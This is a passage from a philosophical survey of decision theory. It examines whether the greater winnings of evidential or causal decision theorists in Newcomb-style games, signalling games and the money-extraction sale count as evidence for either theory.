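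As Weatherson summarizes the complaint, Eva and Casey are in different situations at the first stage. Eva expects to follow EDT later and Casey expects to follow CDT, which affects whether the fee is worth paying. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, side with Ahmed here although they reject EDT.

The complaint is correct about the fee. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would pay it too, so the two theories don't differ in what they recommend for the first choice taken alone. Weatherson doubts, however, that evidentialists can make this complaint without undermining their original taunt. In Newcomb's problem the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one, so if different expectations make a comparison of winnings unfair, the taunt is unfair too. Moreover, Eva expects to buy the box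 after looking because EDT would recommend it, so her following EDT makes the fee worth paying.

### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson designed his own example so that this complaint would not apply. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the chooser sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed, aiming to be right. Before the game, the demon predicted with near-perfect accuracy what she would announce on heads and what she would announce on tails. Her payoffs, in units of value, are:

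| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads every theory recommends Up, and the demon knows this. The theories can differ only about what to say on tails. If the demon foresaw Up on tails as well, her saying Up tells him nothing, so he tosses a coin of his own to make his guess. He does the same if she surprises him by saying Down. If he foresaw Down on tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. When the coin has landed tails, her expected payoffs are therefore:

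| | Demon foresaw Up on tails | Demon foresaw Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

Because the demon is almost always right, an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and says Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

It is less clear what a causalist should say, because neither row is better in both columns. Weatherson focuses on a version of CDT that Gallow published in 2020. In a table like this one, it favours the row with the larger total, which is Up, by 74 to 66. Someone who follows this theory says Up on both heads and tails, so the demon can only guess. She averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

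Not every causalist does so well. Weatherson reports that Arntzenius's version of CDT agrees with EDT here, and that Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would permit either announcement. The standard causalist formula favors Up on tails only if the chooser's credence that the demon predicted Up is above one quarter.

On tails the evidentialist does better than Gallow's follower, getting 44 to the follower's 34. On heads both say Up, but she gets 40 and the follower gets 220. The demon knows what she would have said on tails, so on heads her announcement reveals how the coin landed. Like Eva, she would favour one plan beforehand but chooses differently once she has information. Before the toss, EDT values a plan of always saying Up at 127 and the strategy she will actually follow at 42. She would pay up to 85 units not to see the coin, because she would then say Up every time and the demon would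 learn nothing.

Weatherson argues that Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply here, since all choosers who see tails know that they would have said Up on heads and that the demon foresaw it. This shared knowledge isn't quite enough to give them the same beliefs. A chooser who knows which theory she follows can infer what the demon foresaw for tails, and evidentialists and followers of Gallow will infer different things. But as Weatherson describes the two theories, neither one's advice depends on credences about what the demon foresaw for tails, so this difference can't explain why their followers choose differently.

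He does not offer the game as an argument against EDT. Changing the 400 to any other payoff x above zero leaves both theories' advice the same. The evidentialist's average stays at 42, while the average for Gallow's follower becomes (108 + x)/4, so the evidentialist is richer whenever x is below 60. Who ends up richer therefore depends on a payoff for heads, where the theories agree, and that payoff plays no part in their disagreement about tails. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the argument from riches, and he would say the same of a follower of Gallow who used it against them.

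### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think neither Arntzenius's example nor Wells's clearly shows a problem for EDT. In their own example, no later decision depends on the evidentialist's choice. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. First they put him through two rounds. In each round, a light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

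If John doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the light he is looking at may be red only because he paid in the earlier round, so it is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein work out a version in which the lights in the two rounds always differ in brightness, so he never has the same experience twice. In that version, his credence in torture is about 87% if he pays. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough. Under CDT, he should keep his dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin. For readers who object to the memory loss, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a variant with twins who are sure to choose alike.

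John's choice itself makes him poorer, because all he buys is a less informative light. An evidentialist could defend him as Ahmed defended Mary, by comparing only people who have the same evidence when they choose. Torture follows about 87% of the red lights that payers see, against 90% for non-payers. But the payers' figure is lower because paying gives them extra red lights. The captors torture half of each group, and each payer pays an average of $1.09.

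## When a difference in winnings counts against a theory

Causalists excuse their smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem by saying that the million was never available to them. Evidentialists also have excuses for the games they lose. To tell good excuses from bad ones, Wells distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and because of one's decisions.

### Opportunities and decisions

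His example, Bluecomb, has the same two boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's eye color rather than on a predicted choice. A reliable observer looked at the agent's eyes the day before and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged them to be blue. Otherwise he left it empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue becomes far richer, but she gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the second box, while Green gets as much as he could have.

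Evidentialists agree that Blue chooses badly. An agent who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about the box from her choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If blue-eyed people tended to follow some silly theory that recommends one box, its followers would be richer on average than everyone else, but the best explanation would be their eyes, not the merits of the theory. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box only for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then richer because people with that property more often find a million in the box.

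Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists where known causalists choose from a five-star menu, while known evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would count that as evidence for CDT.

Winnings can still be good evidence about choices. In Wells's coin toss without the light, Watson always takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley always pays the $3,000 and loses $2,000. Dudley finds a cheque as often as Watson does, so he is poorer only because he pays.

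Wells concludes that we can judge people's choices by comparing their winnings only if they had an equal opportunity to succeed. Their winnings must not reflect systematic differences in their circumstances, by which he means the dependency hypotheses that are true of them. Watson and Dudley meet this condition, but Eva and Casey don't, because with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, Eva faces a full box in nine rounds out of ten and Casey in only one. Wells therefore rejects the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in Newcomb's problem.

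### What each side holds fixed

An evidentialist can object that the dinner is a poor analogy because the host rewards people for their theory, whereas the predictor responds only to which boxes they will take. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this distinction to defend their own theory, which differs from EDT but also recommends one box. They write that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They accept that a dilemma is unfair if it rewards people for how they reach a decision, but see nothing unfair in rewarding a predicted act.

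This is a good defence of the game's rules, but Wells's condition is about the comparison of winnings. Bluecomb doesn't reward anyone for holding a theory either, yet Blue's riches are not evidence that she chose well.

A better answer for the evidentialist is that Green knows his eyes are green, so he can expect an empty box whatever he does. Casey has no such information, and she, like Eva, can expect far more if she takes one box than if she takes both. If we judge people's opportunities by what they can expect given each act, Casey and Eva had the same opportunities and Casey wasted hers. According to Schwarz, Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation when she chooses, but thinks this is irrelevant.

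Both sides could agree that a fair comparison matches people in everything except their choices and whatever depends on those choices. They disagree about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on the choice in the relevant sense. Ahmed compares people who have the same information, and among them one-boxers are richer. Schwarz compares people who also share every relevant fact outside their control, including what is in the box, and among them two-boxers are $1,000 richer. Ahmed objects that causalists can't justify their grouping without begging the question. Schwarz agrees but says Ahmed can't justify his own grouping without doing so either, and concludes that these arguments always beg the question.

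The formulas for the two theories help to explain the deadlock. EDT values an act at the average it would earn if each dependency hypothesis were true as often as people who do that act should expect. CDT values it at the average it would earn if each hypothesis were true at the same rate whichever act people did. Each theory therefore recommends the act that earns the most in the comparison its followers consider fair. But a causalist still has to say how often each hypothesis should be true in her comparison, which is hard.

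### Gallow's search for a fair comparison

Gallow works through the difficulty in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica grants that anyone can be unlucky once, but argues that over many rounds her average winnings will almost certainly approach $900,000 and Chloe's $101,000, and she thinks that whatever is rational once is rational every time. She requires only that the people compared face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. So she isn't troubled by Fred, who had different evidence when he played an earlier game with two transparent boxes. He saw a million in one, left the thousand in the other, and ended up richer than Erica, who had seen an empty box.

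Chloe finds it too drastic to deny that rational choice has any connection with money. She proposes instead to judge both players over the same set of rounds. Erica asks which set, since Chloe's credence that the million is there changes as she leans towards one choice or the other. Chloe settles on the rounds she should expect to face once she has chosen. An act is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in those rounds. By this test two-boxing is rational, because it averages $101,000 in a two-boxer's rounds, where one-boxing would have averaged $100,000. One-boxing is irrational, because two-boxing would have earned $1,000 more in a one-boxer's rounds.

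Erica replies with a game in which a player must open either a black door or a white door. There is $100 behind whichever door the predictor expected the player not to open, and he is right 80% of the time. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same rounds. The reverse holds for someone who always opens the white door, so both choices fail Chloe's test.

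Chloe next suggests picking a door at random, because both doors look equally good to her when she is equally likely to open either. She expects this to earn $50 on average, but that figure assumes the predictor can't foresee how her random picks will turn out. If it can, she will find the money only 20% of the time and still average $20.

This pretence becomes costly in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is seven-eighths likely to take X. If she plays that way, she averages $11.25 a round, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can't blame her lower winnings on her opportunities, because she could have taken $20 in every round.

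Chloe therefore stops trying to equalize opportunities and instead measures how much each choice adds. Similarly, we judge how wise an investor is by what he did with his fortune, not by the fact that he inherited it. For each act, she takes what it earns in the rounds she would expect to face if she did it, and subtracts what the alternative would have earned in those same rounds.

| Game | Choice | Average winnings | Alternative in the same rounds | Value added |
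|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelopes | Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe now chooses whichever act has the highest figure in the last column. She can take both boxes, and she can open either door without being irrational. But she has to take envelope X, and will average $10 while Erica averages $20. Like Lewis, she concludes that irrational people can be rewarded with riches, though she now has a measure of rationality other than riches.

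Chloe has also abandoned orthodox CDT, which values every option using the credences the agent has when choosing. She instead values each act using the credences she would have if she did it, as Gallow's followers do in Weatherson's signalling game. Erica is not persuaded. She still thinks she deserves credit for the millions in her rounds, because leaving the thousand behind was evidence that the millions were there.

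### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, keeps the connection between rationality and success, but argues that we should test decision theories rather than acts. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug in an experiment. If the experimenter varies people's acts and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the theory people follow, starting before the prediction, people with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view someone can favour one-boxing without being an evidentialist.

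He says a proper test requires that the agents' credences match the real chances, that they have unlimited ability to calculate, and that nobody rewards or punishes them simply for holding their theory. The last condition rules out Schwarz's dinner but not Newcomb's problem, where the predictor pays agents according to the act it expects from them.

Evidentialists do poorly in some of these tests. If both boxes are transparent, evidentialists and causalists both take the two boxes and usually get only the thousand. People who would leave the thousand behind even then usually get the million. Wells describes a version in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that she would take both boxes if she looked. People who look and still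 take one box do better than she does, since they pay no fee.

Wells calls the theory these people follow "insane" and treats their success as further proof that riches in such games come from opportunities. Greene counts the same success in a theory's favour. They disagree about whether a good theory may tell someone to turn down $1,000 when she can see exactly what is in both boxes, and comparing winnings won't settle that.

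Greene doesn't offer a finished theory. Under one candidate, from Edward McClennen, people carry out plans they made earlier, but this doesn't help anyone who first hears of the predictor after the box is filled. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every proper test. If he is right, the ranking of theories will depend on which problems we include and how much weight we give each one.

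In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) gives a more exact test of this kind. He asks which theory a policymaker should promote across a population to maximize average winnings. Let Δ be how much promoting CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing. Promoting CDT gains each person $1,000 but costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better if Δ is less than 0.001.

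We can't infer Δ from the winnings of existing one-boxers and two-boxers. With the 80% predictor in Neal's town, who uses church and library records, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But if the policymaker teaches everyone decision theory and the records stay the same, Δ is zero, and the townspeople would win $1,000 less on average if they all learned to take one box than if they all learned to take both. With a predictor who can detect what people have learned by scanning their brains, Δ could be close to one, and EDT would do far better.

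A causalist can accept all these figures. She already agrees that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction may make her richer. She denies only that the theory it is most profitable to have learned must be right about what to do once the box is full or empty.

### A sale in which causalists lose money

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can say that richer people had more money in front of them. That reply doesn't work for a game that she chooses to play and that loses her money on average. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a game. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

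Whichever box he buys, it has a 25% chance of containing the money, so his expected result is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying neither. Under CDT, the buyer uses his unconditional credences about the prediction. Call them p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for neither. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be a half or more. For that box:

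U(buying) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

A causalist therefore buys a box, although he knows that he will regret it as soon as he has paid.

Wells's condition is relevant here because evidentialists and causalists have different opportunities, but the evidentialists' are better. The seller usually expects evidentialists to buy nothing, so she usually puts money in both boxes, and they leave it there. The causalist is poorer only because he buys a box, when he could have bought nothing and ended with zero whatever the seller had predicted.

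Causalists do worse here even when we group people by what is in the boxes, as Schwarz wants, and not just on Ahmed's grouping. Suppose that causalists buy each box equally often, and that when the seller is wrong about them she has predicted the other box. Then whichever box is full, three quarters of the causalists facing it have bought the empty one. The causalists in each group lose an average of 25 cents, while people who face the same boxes and decline lose nothing. So Schwarz is too pessimistic when he says that arguments from riches always beg the question. He could reply that the best act in each group is still to buy the full box, but CDT doesn't reliably lead people to it.

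Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causalist can't bind himself to buy nothing, and he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. As with the fee in Wells's game, the payment doesn't count against the theory he follows on Monday, since an evidentialist who expected to become a causalist by Tuesday would pay too.

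The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. If she predicts his choice correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him not to buy. He will still value one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, and will lose about 5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

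He could earn 50 cents on average by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But orthodox CDT doesn't require this, because it never values the toss above the better of the two boxes. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so under CDT he wouldn't toss it.

The causalist might instead defend the Monday payment by pointing out that each theory sometimes recommends different things at different times. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, he would pay to commit himself to one box, and afterwards he takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that he loses his influence over the prediction between those two choices. He loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

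Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in a similar game by Jack Spencer and Wells, in which the agent may take a safe $40 or one of two boxes that a predictor has filled to frustrate her. He shows that a causalist who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can take the safe $40. One of his rules weights each gain by the square of the probability of getting it. Applied to the sale, with the money equally likely to be in either box, this makes buying worth:

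−$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25

So the cautious causalist declines. But once he is sure he will decline, he should think both boxes are probably full. If the seller's mistakes are evenly spread, his credence that each box is full rises to 87.5%, and buying is worth about $1.30. Caution therefore doesn't reliably stop him from buying, and Oesterheld and Conitzer specify a risk-neutral buyer anyway.

Solomon also says that causalists needn't worry about the average losses of people who take the boxes, since those averages come from conditional probabilities of the kind causalists already ignore in Newcomb's problem. This reply is consistent, but a causalist who gives it is no longer objecting that the opportunities were unequal, and is instead refusing to count foreseeable losses as evidence against a theory at all.

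Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they discuss a change that would let a causalist avoid it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could have several sets of credences instead of one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. He would judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes would then look like bad purchases, so he would buy neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every set. The causalist's losses in the sale therefore count against the orthodox formula, which uses a single set of credences, and not against two-boxing.
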